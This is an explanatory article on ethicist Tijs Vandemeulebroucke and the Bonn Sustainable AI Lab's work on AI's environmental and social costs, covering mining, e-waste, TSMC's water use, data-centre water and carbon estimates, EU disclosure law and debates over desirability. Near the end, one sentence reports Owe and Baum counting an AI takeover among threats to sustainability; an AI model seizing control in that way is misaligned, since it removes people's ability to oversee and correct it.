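# Tijs Vandemeulebroucke on the environmental and social sustainability of AI

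## The two meanings of sustainable AI, and which comes first

Tijs Vandemeulebroucke is an ethicist who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) harms the environment and the people who live and work near its mines, factories and waste sites. He came to the subject from healthcare ethics and has done much of this work with colleagues at the University of Bonn, especially Aimee van Wynsberghe and Larissa Bolte. Their field is called sustainable AI, which can mean either using AI to reach environmental or social goals or limiting the damage that AI itself does. Vandemeulebroucke thinks the damage has to be debated before any of the uses.

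### Sustainability, and AI's place in it

The standard definition of sustainable development comes from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, which describes it as providing for people living now "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal* (2023), the RWTH Aachen University ethicists Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel trace the word "sustainable" back to the forestry of Hans Carl von Carlowitz (1645–1714), whose rule was to fell no more wood than can grow back.

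Most writers divide sustainability into three pillars, ecological, social and economic. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) credits this division to the economist Edward Barbier, who proposed it in 1987, while Heilinger and colleagues rely on a literature review that found no single origin. The bigger difficulty is that the pillars aren't ranked. If a government can reduce poverty only by clearing a forest, the pillars imply that both the poverty and the forest matter, but not which should take priority.

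Van Wynsberghe (2021), in *Sustainable AI*, gave what was, to her knowledge, the first academic definition of sustainable AI. She called it "a movement to foster change in the entire lifecycle of AI products", from the first idea through training, re-tuning and use to governance, "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". She divided it into two branches. *AI for sustainability* means applying AI to sustainability goals, for example to bring clean energy to some of the roughly 600 million people who then lacked modern electricity. *Sustainability of AI* means assessing and reducing the burden of developing and using AI systems, for example by measuring the carbon emissions from training a model (fitting it to large amounts of data).

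She thought researchers had neglected the sustainability of AI. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), she said she had drawn the distinction to remind people that AI needs a physical infrastructure, and that people still need to assess a technology when they use it for sustainability.

### Vandemeulebroucke and the Bonn lab

Vandemeulebroucke took master's degrees in theology and religious studies (2013) and philosophy (2015) and a doctorate in biomedical sciences (2019), all at KU Leuven in Belgium. His early publications, listed on the University of Bonn's profile page *Dr. Tijs Vandemeulebroucke*, are mostly about robots in the care of older people. In 2021 he joined the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, which van Wynsberghe heads. The lab officially launched on 25 November that year, according to its *News* page. It studies the negative environmental,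 social and economic effects of AI, and its page *About the Sustainable AI Lab* starts from van Wynsberghe's two branches.

His own project there was titled "A Global Care-Ethical Approach to Sustainable AI in Healthcare". Care ethics starts from relationships of dependence and care between people, while other moral theories start from rules or the sum of good results. The project was about a tension between patients in rich countries, who may gain from medical AI, and communities elsewhere that live with the mining and waste.

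His output on sustainable AI is small, and he shares much of it. Four pieces matter most here:

- *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability* (2022), an article with Bolte and van Wynsberghe. Bolte wrote the first draft. It asks which technology is worth having, as well as how to make technology safe.
- A 2022 editorial for a special issue of the journal *Sustainability*, with van Wynsberghe, Bolte and Jamila Nachid. He and Bolte wrote the first draft.
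- A talk of June 2023 for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute.
- An article of 2024 on AI in healthcare, his alone, which sorts ethical problems into five levels from the individual to the historical.

*Towards the Sustainability of AI* (2023), the volume in which van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues reprinted the special issue, contains the statements on who drafted what. PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers and their work, also lists a co-written 2025 article, *Being Blinded by the Concrete*, and a 2026 reply to its critic Jeroen Hopster. The 2025 article criticises the philosophy of technology for overlooking how technical objects come from particular environments and labour.

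### A condition on using AI for the environment

In his talk to the Goethe-Institut audience, Vandemeulebroucke first went through what people hope AI will do for the environment. It might predict how forest fires spread or where poachers will hunt, make energy and farming more efficient, or test a climate policy in a model before a government adopts it. He then said that he and his colleagues think AI may serve environmental goals only when people develop and use it "in a sustainable manner", by which he meant that it does not harm the natural environment.

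Van Wynsberghe had already expressed this idea two years earlier, writing that "AI for sustainability cannot be achieved without simultaneously addressing the sustainability of AI". But "addressing" is a mild word, since a developer can address a problem without solving it. She also wanted both branches treated at the same time, while Vandemeulebroucke put the debate about AI's own sustainability before "we even start to debate" its uses.

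How much the condition rules out depends on what "sustainable" means in it. Vandemeulebroucke's wording, read literally, allows no negative impact. On a looser reading, AI is sustainable if it prevents more damage than it causes. On a third reading, the people who build and run a system must keep its damage as low as they can.

To see how much the two meanings differ, suppose an AI system saves 1,000 tonnes of CO2 a year by helping a power company match supply to demand, while making and running the system emits 50 tonnes a year.

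On the strict reading, the system fails, and it would still fail if it emitted only one tonne. So would every system that runs on mined and manufactured hardware. The ordinary idea of sustainability does not require such a severe conclusion. Carlowitz let foresters cut as many trees as the forest could replace, whereas "no negative impact" would forbid cutting even one.

On the balance reading the system passes easily, with 950 tonnes to spare.

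It passes the test of minimised harm only if the company could not have got the same result with lower emissions, which the two figures don't show. Often the company could have. *Challenging AI for Sustainability* (Falk and van Wynsberghe, 2023) cites an earlier study in which electricity from renewable sources carries as little as 20 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and electricity from fossil fuels as much as 820. If all 50 tonnes came from computing on the dirtiest supply, the same computing on the cleanest would emit a little over one tonne. A company that ignored this option would fail the test despite its 950 tonnes. A system can also pass the test and still harm the climate. If it saves 10 tonnes and cannot emit less than 50, it passes but adds a net 40 tonnes of emissions.

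Vandemeulebroucke's wording supports the strict reading, but he was giving a talk, and his accompanying slides, *AI and Sustainability*, leave the condition out. His advice at the end of the talk fits a milder view. He asked that large technology companies answer for their impacts and "at the very minimum" disclose them, and that societies separate what they need AI for from what they wish to do with it. Someone who thought all present AI was already ruled out would have little use for that distinction. He is milder still in print. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine*, Vandemeulebroucke (2024) quotes with approval the World Health Organization's recommendation that designers minimise the ecological footprint of AI systems and raise their energy efficiency.

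Van Wynsberghe has moved between readings too. Her 2021 article recommends a "proportionality framework", a form of balancing in which institutions would judge whether the task a model performs is worth the carbon footprint of training it. In the AlgorithmWatch interview a year later, she said that companies should not build AI if they cannot build it sustainably.

Sophia Falk, also at the Bonn lab, and van Wynsberghe give the most careful version of the condition in an article Vandemeulebroucke did not co-write. They would reserve the label "AI for Sustainability" for systems that meet three requirements. The system must supply information, for instance by monitoring or forecasting, it must be tied to an action that serves an environmental goal, and its developers must have analysed and reduced its own environmental damage. A system that only forecasts would get the lesser label "AI towards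 Sustainability".

They insist on action because of the July 2021 flood in western Germany, which killed 184 people. Policymakers knew that certain areas were in danger, but about a third of respondents to a later survey said they had received no warning. By this standard, Vandemeulebroucke's forest-fire example does not qualify until somebody acts on the forecast. A crop-spraying system in Brazil does qualify, because it used computer vision to find weeds and reduced weed spraying by 61% on average.

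Falk and van Wynsberghe ask developers to account for damage and mitigate it, which is close to the reading that harm should be minimised. They are also regulating a label, so a company that loses it can go on running its system. Vandemeulebroucke's condition governs use, and a company that fails it should switch its system off. His version therefore needs the stronger defence. It also raises the question of why a system that protects forests should have to meet a test that a system for placing advertisements does not. Falk and van Wynsberghe address this in a footnote, where they hold all AI applications accountable for their environmental harm.

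### Is a net benefit enough?

The obvious objection to any condition stricter than balance is that it could leave the environment worse off. Refusing the power company's system to avoid 50 tonnes of emissions means accepting 1,000 tonnes instead. Global estimates seem to support this objection. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by an amount equal to about 5% of energy-related emissions. It expected data centres' electricity use, for AI and everything else, to account for less than 1.5% of the energy sector's emissions over the same period.

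Critics of the objection doubt the savings, partly because of the rebound effect. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use reduces the saving. Heilinger and colleagues give the example of AI that tunes a car engine to its driver's habits and road conditions. Each trip burns less fuel, so driving costs less and people may drive more. The editorial that Vandemeulebroucke drafted with Bolte also mentions rebound effects but doesn't discuss them in detail.

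Rebound alone seldom determines whether an AI system reduces emissions overall. In the invented case, it would have to cancel 95% of the saving before the benefit disappeared. It becomes serious when the saving itself is also in doubt. Falk and van Wynsberghe point out that the same forecast of energy demand can help a government plan wind farms or secure imports of fossil fuel. If only a tenth of the promised 1,000 tonnes were saved and rebound cancelled half of that, the system would save only the 50 tonnes it emits. The Energy Agency's 5% is open to the same doubts, since it describes what could happen with wide adoption.

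The environmental harm is uncertain too. Training the language model BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the electricity used for computing, and Falk and van Wynsberghe report that the surrounding infrastructure added 14.6 tonnes. Neither figure includes making or scrapping the hardware. They conclude that nobody can yet calculate whether the net effect of AI for sustainability is positive. This is a problem for the balance reading, which depends on that calculation, but it doesn't support the strict reading, because not knowing the net effect is no reason to require zero harm.

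The remaining reply would hold even if every figure were certain. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a tonne saved in Germany cancels a tonne emitted in Taiwan, but no saving elsewhere cleans polluted water near a mine. Vandemeulebroucke argues in his 2024 article that the environmental and social burdens of AI fall most heavily on the communities least likely to enjoy its benefits. A net carbon saving is then little evidence that those communities are better off, because the benefits go mostly to other people.

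The balance test remains a minimum requirement after these replies, because there is no case for an environmental use of AI that does more environmental harm than good. But a developer who passes that test must still account for any avoidable harm and say who bears the rest. This combined condition would be weaker than the one Vandemeulebroucke stated in 2023, but much easier to defend.

### Thin and thick sustainability

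Carbon emissions are also only one of the effects to consider. Heilinger and colleagues restate van Wynsberghe's distinction as one between ends and means, and apply both sides of it to the environmental and social pillars of sustainability. They leave out the economic pillar because they think it matters only as a support for the other two.

| | Environmental | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** (how people make, run and discard the system) | Energy use, toxic waste | Working conditions in mines, how companies obtain data |
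| **Ends** (what people use it for) | Estimating biodiversity in remote areas | Wider access to good education |

A system that does well in some of the four cells has "thin" sustainability, and one that does well in every cell that applies to it has "thick" sustainability. Heilinger and colleagues think only the thick kind should be called "sustainable" without qualification. The cells can conflict. They imagine an AI system for protecting biodiversity that recommends clearing people out of settlements where they have lived for generations, which is a success in one cell and a failure in another. The power company's figure of 950 tonnes measures only the carbon in the environmental column and doesn't show who mined the metals.

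Heilinger and colleagues raise the objection that an improvement in one cell is surely welcome if no other cell gets worse. They answer that "sustainable" is a powerful word, which companies and governments want for commercial and political reasons, and that applying it to partial progress helps them disguise harmful practices. This is a good reason to withhold the word but no reason to refuse the improvement, and they do not claim otherwise. They say that small steps may be necessary on the way to thick sustainability but do not count as having reached it.

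Their standard is still severe. They would keep it even if no existing AI technology met it, and they suspect that none will in an economy committed to permanent growth, because the growing number of systems will use up whatever each one saves. They also never say how good a result has to be for a cell to count as positive. Readers must therefore choose again, for each of the four cells, between requiring no harm, a favourable balance or the least possible harm. In the row for means, few developers have begun to collect the facts needed to make that choice.

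## AI as a world object: its material and human costs

Before developers can collect facts about how an AI system is made, somebody has to decide where the system begins and ends. In a 2022 editorial, van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues drew that boundary very widely. They urged readers to think of AI as a *world object*, a term they took from the French philosopher Michel Serres. Quoting another philosopher, Andrew Feenberg, they explained that such an object "affects the world as a whole".

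Their reasoning is short. Software can't run without hardware, and hardware exists only because people around the world mine, manufacture, ship and use things. The editors sort this activity into three global networks:

- The *socio-environmental* network supplies raw materials and labour.
- The *material* network turns them into chips and other equipment.
- The *digital* network does the computing.

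The middle name varies. Vandemeulebroucke's slides from 2023 have "socio-technical" and his 2024 article has "socio-material", but the content hardly changes.

Vandemeulebroucke contrasts this picture with what he calls the "local isolationist view", which treats an AI system as a digital tool that arrives in one place, such as a hospital or a region, where people must adjust to it. Someone assessing a forest-fire forecaster this way would ask whether its forecasts are accurate and who can see its data. Treating it as a world object means also asking who mined the copper in its servers and where the servers will go when they wear out.

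The editors called their description of AI as a world object an invitation to shift perspective. It isn't a finished theory, and it works best as a list of places to look for harm. Engineers already use life-cycle assessment to add up a product's damage from extraction to disposal, and the editorial's special issue includes an article applying this method to AI. The editors' description adds the workers involved. However, it doesn't distinguish AI from other products, such as televisions, that also depend on mines and factories.

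### Mines and waste sites

Vandemeulebroucke's account of mining is mostly qualitative. Mines and the roads used to transport ore destroy habitats. Toxic substances used to extract the minerals get into soil, water and air, and badly closed mines continue to pollute. People nearby have a higher risk of cancer and lung disease. He describes the labour conditions in most of these mines as "highly questionable", and in his Goethe-Institut talk he said that some come close to human rights violations. He doesn't identify specific mines or say how many workers are affected, so his work doesn't show how common the worst conditions are or which minerals they affect.

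He said that mining causes 10% of global CO2 emissions, five times as much as aviation. He gave no source for this figure in the talk or slides, and he leaves it out when he discusses mining in his 2024 article. Any such total depends on whether it counts smelting and refining, which use a great deal of energy. The total also includes iron for bridges and coal for power stations, so even if 10% is right, it does not measure AI's contribution.

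Machines eventually become e-waste, meaning discarded electrical and electronic equipment. Vandemeulebroucke reports that the world produced 53.6 million tonnes of it in 2019 and may produce 74.7 million tonnes a year by 2030. Formal systems such as licensed recycling handled 17.4% of the 2019 total. Informal workers, many of them women and children, process most of the rest by burning it, heating it or soaking it in chemical baths to recover metals such as gold and copper. The smoke and residue poison the workers and the ground, and rain washes more toxic substances out of dumped electronics.

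On this point, his talk was less careful than the article. He said that everything outside the formal systems ends up in illegal landfills or with informal recyclers, and mentioned the big dumps in Ghana. But the 17.4% figure covers only what formal systems handled, so it can't show what happened to the other 44 million tonnes. Some old equipment sits in drawers, and some goes out with household rubbish. The article's claim that informal workers process the majority is less sweeping, but it also needs evidence beyond that figure.

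### Chip factories

For the second network, he relies mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. This is his best-documented case because the company publishes detailed accounts.

Vandemeulebroucke wrote that TSMC used up to 63 million tonnes of water in 2019. That is about right. TSMC's *2020 Corporate Social Responsibility Report* gives 58.0 million tonnes of tap water for its Taiwanese plants that year and 6.3 million for its subsidiaries, a total of 64.3 million. But the figure is now well out of date, as TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives a total of 127.1 million tonnes for 2025, about twice as much.

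In his talk, Vandemeulebroucke put TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity use at 5% in 2019 and 7.2% in 2022, citing the Guardian and Greenpeace for the earlier figure. Taiwan Insight's *Water Nexus* (2025) gives a slightly lower share, 6.4%. It also puts the company's water use at 150,000 tonnes a day, half of what TSMC now reports for its Taiwanese sites. TSMC's electricity use grew from about 16 terawatt-hours in 2020 to nearly 29 in 2025. The 2025 figure follows from the company's report that the 5.78 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity it bought or generated made up 20.1% of its electricity. Vandemeulebroucke acknowledged that the company was moving towards cleaner power, but its Taiwanese plants got only 11.4% of their electricity from renewable sources in 2025.

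Part of the reason is that better chips are harder to make. The extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits use more than ten times as much energy as the previous generation. Mongabay's *Ever smarter consumer electronics push world toward environmental brink* (2024) cites research by Marcello Ruberti in which resource use and waste rise as chips become more capable. Older factories, however, have become more efficient. TSMC used 8.8% more water per layer of circuitry in 2025 than in 2010, but would have used 13.2% less without its newest plants.

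His claim about drought needs more correction than his numbers do. He told the Goethe-Institut audience that TSMC's water use had contributed to local droughts, and that in 2021 the company clashed with farmers whose fields had dried out. The drought occurred because, for the first time since 1964, no typhoon filled Taiwan's reservoirs in 2020. Fortune (2021) reported during the shortage that the island's chip industry was "not normally a noticeable drain on communal resources".

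That description is hard to reconcile with TSMC's own local figures. Around the Hsinchu Science Park, the company took about 10.3% of the regional water supply in 2020 and 14.8% in 2025. Its share rose from 8.5% to 12.4% around Tainan and stayed below 4% in central Taiwan. A user that large leaves less water for everyone else when the rain fails, though it doesn't cause the lack of rain. The government's drought measures include cutting supplies to industry by 5–20% and suspending irrigation, so officials have to decide who goes short. Vandemeulebroucke's 2024 wording, that the company "increased the risk of local droughts", is more accurate, but "made droughts worse for its neighbours" would be better.

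*Climate change puts global semiconductor manufacturing at risk*, an article in The Conversation, cites projections that more than 40% of the chip plants announced since 2021 will be in river basins with high or extremely high water stress. TSMC rates its site in the Arizona desert as high-risk and is building a water reclamation plant there.

TSMC's accounts also support the basic idea of the world object. Of the 49.63 million tonnes of greenhouse gases the company reported for 2025, 73% came from its value chain, such as suppliers of raw materials and equipment, rather than from its own factories and the power it buys for them.

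### Data centres and models

The third network is the one most specific to AI. Vandemeulebroucke's main figure for it is that training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, directly consumed 700,000 litres of clean water. It comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, who calculated it from three quantities:

- Training used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity.
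- Microsoft's American data centres evaporated on average 0.55 litres of water for cooling per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying the two gives about 708,000 litres.
- Power stations evaporate water as well, about 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour on the American average. After an allowance of 17% for cooling and other overheads, that adds 4.73 million litres.

The full estimate is therefore 5.4 million litres, and the number in the talk is only 13% of that. Vandemeulebroucke correctly said "directly", but few listeners will have guessed how much water that excluded. Neither number includes the water used to make the servers, because Li and colleagues found no public data on it.

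No one outside the companies knows where the training took place either, and the location greatly affects how much water it uses. The table shows Li and colleagues' estimates for one training run at several of Microsoft's locations, in millions of litres of water. The last column gives the number of medium-length GPT-3 responses that would use half a litre.

| Location | On site | For electricity | Total | Responses per half-litre |
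|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.03 | 2.26 | 2.29 | 70 |
| US average | 0.71 | 4.73 | 5.44 | 30 |
| Indonesia (projected) | 2.45 | 3.86 | 6.30 | 26 |
| India (projected) | 0.00 | 6.34 | 6.34 | 25 |
| Finland (projected) | 0.01 | 6.55 | 6.56 | 25 |
| Washington State | 1.22 | 14.06 | 15.29 | 11 |

In the talk he added that training in parts of Asia would have tripled the water needed. That is roughly right for cooling water in Indonesia but wrong for India, where the planned site would evaporate no cooling water. The total water needed for training in either country is only about 16% above the American average. He also put the water needed for use at half a litre for 20 to 50 questions and answers, but Li and colleagues now give a range of 10 to 50 responses.

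He then asked his audience to imagine billions of people using such a system routinely. If a billion people each asked for ten responses a day, at the American average of 17 millilitres per response, they would use about 62 million cubic metres of water a year, close to the amount of tap water TSMC took in 2019. Training GPT-3, by contrast, evaporated about as much water as TSMC took in 45 minutes. So a popular model's water consumption comes mostly from its use, not its training. Yet *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on AI's water use, finds that deployment is far less well documented than training.

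Newer systems may need much less water per answer. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.26 millilitres. As *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out, this counts only cooling water, so it should be compared with the 2.2 millilitres of cooling water in the GPT-3 estimate. On that basis Gemini uses about an eighth as much, though the comparison is rough because a median prompt and a medium-length response are different things. The full GPT-3 estimate of 17 millilitres is 65 times Google's figure, mostly because Google's figure leaves out the water used by power stations.

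Writers often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. *Withdrawal* is all the water taken from a river or an aquifer, including any later returned. *Consumption* is the part lost, through evaporation or otherwise. Li and colleagues project that AI will withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, several times Denmark's annual withdrawal, but consume only 0.38–0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* gives the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use by default only for consumption. Where the water is used matters more to local residents than either total. The American West and Southwest hold about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint when adjusted for scarcity.

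Vandemeulebroucke made a mistake in his carbon comparison. He said that training a language-processing model had emitted about 34,000 kilograms of CO2, while an average person emits 11,000 kilograms a year. Both figures go back to a table in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which is in pounds. The table lists 11,023 pounds (5,000 kilograms) for the average person and 78,468 pounds (about 35,600 kilograms) for the model, so he seems to have converted only the model's figure. The mistake weakened his point, because training the model emitted about seven times as much as a person does in a year, rather than the three times he gave.

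But the larger number covers a whole research project, in which a team ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days to develop a program that analyses sentences. Strubell and colleagues went through the project's logs. Training the finished program once emitted 39 pounds, or 18 kilograms. The comparison shows how much experimenting can add to emissions. It is a poor guide to the training of today's models, which are vastly larger. The 25 tonnes for BLOOM's computing, mentioned earlier, are a better example of a single run.

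### How much of the damage is AI's?

Vandemeulebroucke's figures for global e-waste and TSMC's water use are totals for electronics, and most of what he reports about mining is broader still. Phones, cars and televisions account for some of these impacts. He partly concedes this in the talk, where he says that mining raises difficult issues for AI "and to be honest, also other digital technologies". But he never estimates AI's share, so a critic can accept every figure and still doubt that AI is much to blame.

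A model's share of the water used to make a server is easy to calculate in principle. Li and colleagues spread that water over the server's working life, so a model that occupies a server for one year out of five is assigned a fifth of it. Impacts further back in the supply chain are harder to assign. Suppose a copper mine sells 3% of its metal to server makers, and a third of their servers run AI. By weight, 1% of the mine's pollution would be attributed to AI. But if the owners dug a new pit only because AI companies had raised the demand for copper, all the damage from that pit would be attributed to AI. People will misunderstand each other if they confuse AI's average share of the pollution with the additional damage that its demand causes.

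AI's share of TSMC's growing water use is also hard to determine. Newly built plants used about 20% of the company's tap water in 2025. TSMC attributes the increase to strong worldwide demand for chips, without separating AI from other uses. The published figures don't show whether AI was the main reason for building those plants. If it was, its share of the extra water is much larger than its share of all the chips TSMC makes.

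*The attribution problem of a seemingly intangible industry* (Falk, van Wynsberghe and Biber-Freudenberger, 2024) examines this difficulty using planetary boundaries, nine limits on pressures such as climate change and freshwater use, beyond which the Earth may become much less hospitable. According to Falk's summary, AI affects six of the nine. That supports the Bonn group's complaint that carbon gets too much attention, but it doesn't supply the missing share, because an industry can affect six boundaries only slightly.

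A defender of Vandemeulebroucke might reply that AI's share of the harm doesn't matter. If a child burns cables to recover copper, a company that profits from the cables can't excuse itself by saying it bought very few. This argument is persuasive about labour conditions and dumping, where the wrong lies in how people are treated, but less so about water and carbon, where the harm depends on the quantity. It also applies to every buyer of electronics, so it gives no reason to treat AI companies more strictly than phone makers.

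His three networks therefore support his case against AI to different degrees. The evidence on data centres is about AI, or at least about computing of which AI is a fast-growing part. The evidence on chips shows large and rising local pressure, with AI as one cause among several. The evidence on mines and waste sites shows that electronics harm people badly, but nobody yet knows how much of that harm would disappear without AI.

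### Disclosure and the law

Much of this uncertainty exists because companies don't publish the figures, which is why Vandemeulebroucke treats transparency as the minimum obligation of large developers. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure how much water they use per unit of energy. Li and colleagues note that developers routinely report carbon emissions from electricity in the documentation they publish with a model, but leave out water.

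Partial disclosure can mislead too. A data centre with dry coolers evaporates no water on site, but it usually needs more electricity, and the power station may evaporate more water than the centre saves. The planned Finnish site in the table would look almost perfect if a report covered only cooling water, though its full water use is worse than the American average. A useful disclosure would give the water evaporated on site and at the power station for each location, along with the water and materials used to make the hardware. TSMC already publishes the share of the regional water supply it takes at each of its Taiwanese science parks, and an AI developer could do the same for its data centres.

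In the talk, Vandemeulebroucke complained that European politicians were handling environmental law and AI law separately, and asked them to join the two. The European Union adopted its AI Act a year later. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see. Providers don't have to publish the figure, and the recording requirement doesn't cover water, minerals or e-waste. Falk and her co-authors concluded that the Act fails to address the environmental challenges of developing AI.

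## Whether an AI system is desirable, and not only safe

Disclosure rules apply to AI systems that somebody has already decided to build. In *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022) argued that ethics should also examine the decision to build them. They made their case by criticising a 2022 report that the Institute for Ecological Economy Research in Berlin published with SustAIn, a project of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

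They welcomed the SustAIn report because so few guidelines on AI ethics dealt with the environment. In an earlier review of 84 sets of guidelines, only 14 mentioned sustainability. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, went through the same collection and could confirm only 11.

### A list without weights

SustAIn defines AI as sustainable if its development and use respect planetary boundaries, do not worsen harmful economic trends and do not endanger social cohesion. It turns this definition into 13 criteria. Some concern the system, such as its energy consumption, and others concern the organisation behind it, such as whether it has a code of conduct.

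Bolte and colleagues call this approach *checklist ethics*. Suppose a forestry agency is choosing between two programs that forecast fires. One meets 11 of the 13 criteria but uses a lot of energy and relies on badly paid data workers. The other meets eight but does well on energy and pay. The agency can't tell from the list which program is more sustainable, or whether good data protection can make up for bad wages.

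Medical ethicists also work from lists of principles. Bolte and colleagues follow the ethicist Mittelstadt in thinking that these lists work in medicine because doctors share both a goal, the patient's well-being, and a long tradition of ethical decisions, and that AI developers have neither.

SustAIn tries to solve this problem by ranking the three pillars of sustainability, with the economy serving the other two. Bolte and colleagues reply that the ranking leaves the relation between nature and society unclear. SustAIn defines ecological sustainability as preserving humanity's scope for action, which makes nature a means to human welfare. But it also expects the economy to "harmonize" ecological and social concerns, which would not need harmonizing if one were part of the other.

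The SustAIn authors offered their criteria as a basis for discussion, as Bolte and colleagues acknowledge, so this criticism is less damaging than it would be to a finished rating system. The SustAIn authors could still add weights or minimum scores, but they would need a reason for choosing them.

### Carefulness and desirability

Bolte and colleagues also criticise SustAIn for an *ethics of carefulness*, which means taking a technology as given and trying to make its design and use safe. They argue that SustAIn's definition of sustainable AI mentions only harms to avoid and doesn't describe any AI that would be good to have. They also point out that its criteria apply to one system at a time, so they miss the effects of building very many. If one system emitting 50 tonnes of CO2 a year meets every criterion, ten thousand similar systems will too, even though they emit 500,000 tonnes in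 total, and nobody applying the criteria has to ask whether all of them are worth building.

The evidence for this accusation is indirect. A definition made up of prohibitions can still rule a system out, and a checklist could include an item on whether anyone needs the system. Friederike Rohde, the SustAIn report's first author, has also looked beyond single systems, discussing sustainability and public-interest AI as matters of distributional justice in Züger (2024), *Interview with Friederike Rohde*.

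The terms "carefulness" and "desirability" come from Vandemeulebroucke's work on healthcare. In *Yes we hear you. Do you hear us?*, Vandemeulebroucke, Cavolo and Gastmans (2022) commented on an article about psychiatric consultations by video. They compared videoconferencing to a *pharmakon*, a medicine that can also be a poison. Videoconferencing lets treatment continue when patient and therapist can't meet, but also lets the patient mute the therapist or end the call.

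In a passage that Bolte and colleagues quote, the three commentators describe carefulness as ethics "from inside the technological paradigm". An *ethics of desirability* examines, from outside the paradigm, the social and political conditions that produced it. In psychiatry, one might ask whether a health service turned to video because patients wanted it or because there were too few therapists. Bolte and van Wynsberghe did not work on the commentary, so this distinction is the part of the 2022 article most clearly traceable to Vandemeulebroucke.

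### Feenberg's house

Asking which technology is desirable makes sense only if the technology could have turned out differently. Bolte and colleagues argue that it could have, following the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. Feenberg holds that every technical object reflects the society that produced it, including its inequalities of power. Even the word "efficient" has no clear meaning until somebody decides what the object is for. Groups with no say in the original design make their demands later. Engineers then meet those demands with additions that make the product more complicated and expensive, so ethics looks like an extra cost.

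Feenberg's example of a better path is an energy-efficient house. A house has to provide shelter, warmth and light. Builders can treat these as three separate problems, or turn the house towards the sun so that one design decision serves all three. Energy efficiency then shapes the whole design instead of being an extra. If the buyers had asked for the cheapest possible house, the builders would have made different choices.

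Bolte and colleagues think AI developers still treat goals such as low energy use as extras. Developers first aim for precise and reliable output, which requires massive amounts of training data, and then face a demand to use little energy. In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rehak (2024) recommends an alternative: small systems that do one job, such as detecting bicycles in images or reducing water use. A city that looked from the start for the least wasteful way to count bicycles would probably not choose a large language model.

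The house example makes the choice look easier than it is, though. Its builders have to meet one measurable demand, while sustainability combines many, some of which may conflict however early designers consider them. Bolte and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that sustainability can guide AI only if people define it as clearly as energy efficiency in houses.

### Can an AI system be sustainable?

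In their own definition, sustainability is a property of complex systems. A complex system, such as an ecosystem or an economy, has many parts and actors that affect one another, exchange information and adapt. It is sustainable if it can keep its organisation and structure and still develop in several ways. On this account, we should ask whether AI helps to maintain such systems or disrupts them.

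Bolte and colleagues conclude that the term "sustainable AI system" is uninteresting at best and a misnomer at worst, and they suggest words such as "responsible" or "trustworthy" for single systems. They argue that sustainability belongs to systems, so an AI system that is only an object can't be sustainable. If it is a complex system, calling it sustainable means only that it can keep itself going, and a program that spreads spam for decades could do that.

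Bolte and van Wynsberghe later illustrated the point with electric cars. An electric car charged with coal power may cause as much greenhouse gas as a petrol car, so nobody can tell from its design alone whether it contributes to sustainability. By the same reasoning, Vandemeulebroucke's 2023 demand that people develop and use AI "in a sustainable manner" fits the 2022 definition only if it is a demand about how AI affects the rivers, forests and communities around it.

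The definition is also descriptive. A brutal mining economy can maintain itself for a long time, so someone also has to decide which systems should last. Bolte and colleagues illustrate this choice with an older dispute in environmental economics. Supporters of *weak sustainability* want to keep the economy growing and accept the loss of natural resources if artificial or human ones make up for it. Supporters of *strong sustainability* think some parts of nature have no substitute. Suppose a company drains a wetland to build a data centre that produces more wealth than the wetland did. Supporters of weak sustainability would see nothing wrong with this, but supporters of strong sustainability could object that the wetland may be irreplaceable.

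Bolte and colleagues don't choose between the two views, and they admit they have no moral framework for deciding which systems are worth maintaining. They leave it to later research to model the systems, judge which deserve protection, and explain how anyone can make such judgements.

That is a serious gap, because it brings back the problem they found in the SustAIn criteria. If a forest and a town's economy both deserve to last, and an AI system helps one but harms the other, their account doesn't resolve the conflict. But it makes the choice of a goal explicit, whereas a list of 13 separate criteria can hide that choice.

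### Animals, ecosystems and the distant future

Owe and Baum try to fill this gap. They think anyone who uses the word "sustainability" should say what ought to last, for how long, and how much effort sustaining it is worth. In September 2021 they searched for research on AI and sustainability and examined 82 relevant publications. Of these, 56 valued only humans for their own sake, ten valued other beings or ecosystems as well, and 16 were too vague to classify. Seventy-four gave no time scale, and none said how much effort sustainability deserved.

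They answer that some non-human beings or ecosystems matter for their own sake, and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs. Since the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, they argue that very long-term sustainability requires settling in space, and therefore keeping civilisation intact until it can do so. Advanced AI could help with this, but they also count an AI takeover among the threats to sustainability.

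Bossert and Hagendorff (2023), in *The ethics of sustainable AI*, base their answer on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. They argue that the theories of justice behind sustainability should cover sentient animals. Protecting these animals can conflict with protecting ecosystems. For example, an AI system that helps wardens find and kill an invasive species may save a lake but harm thousands of sentient animals.

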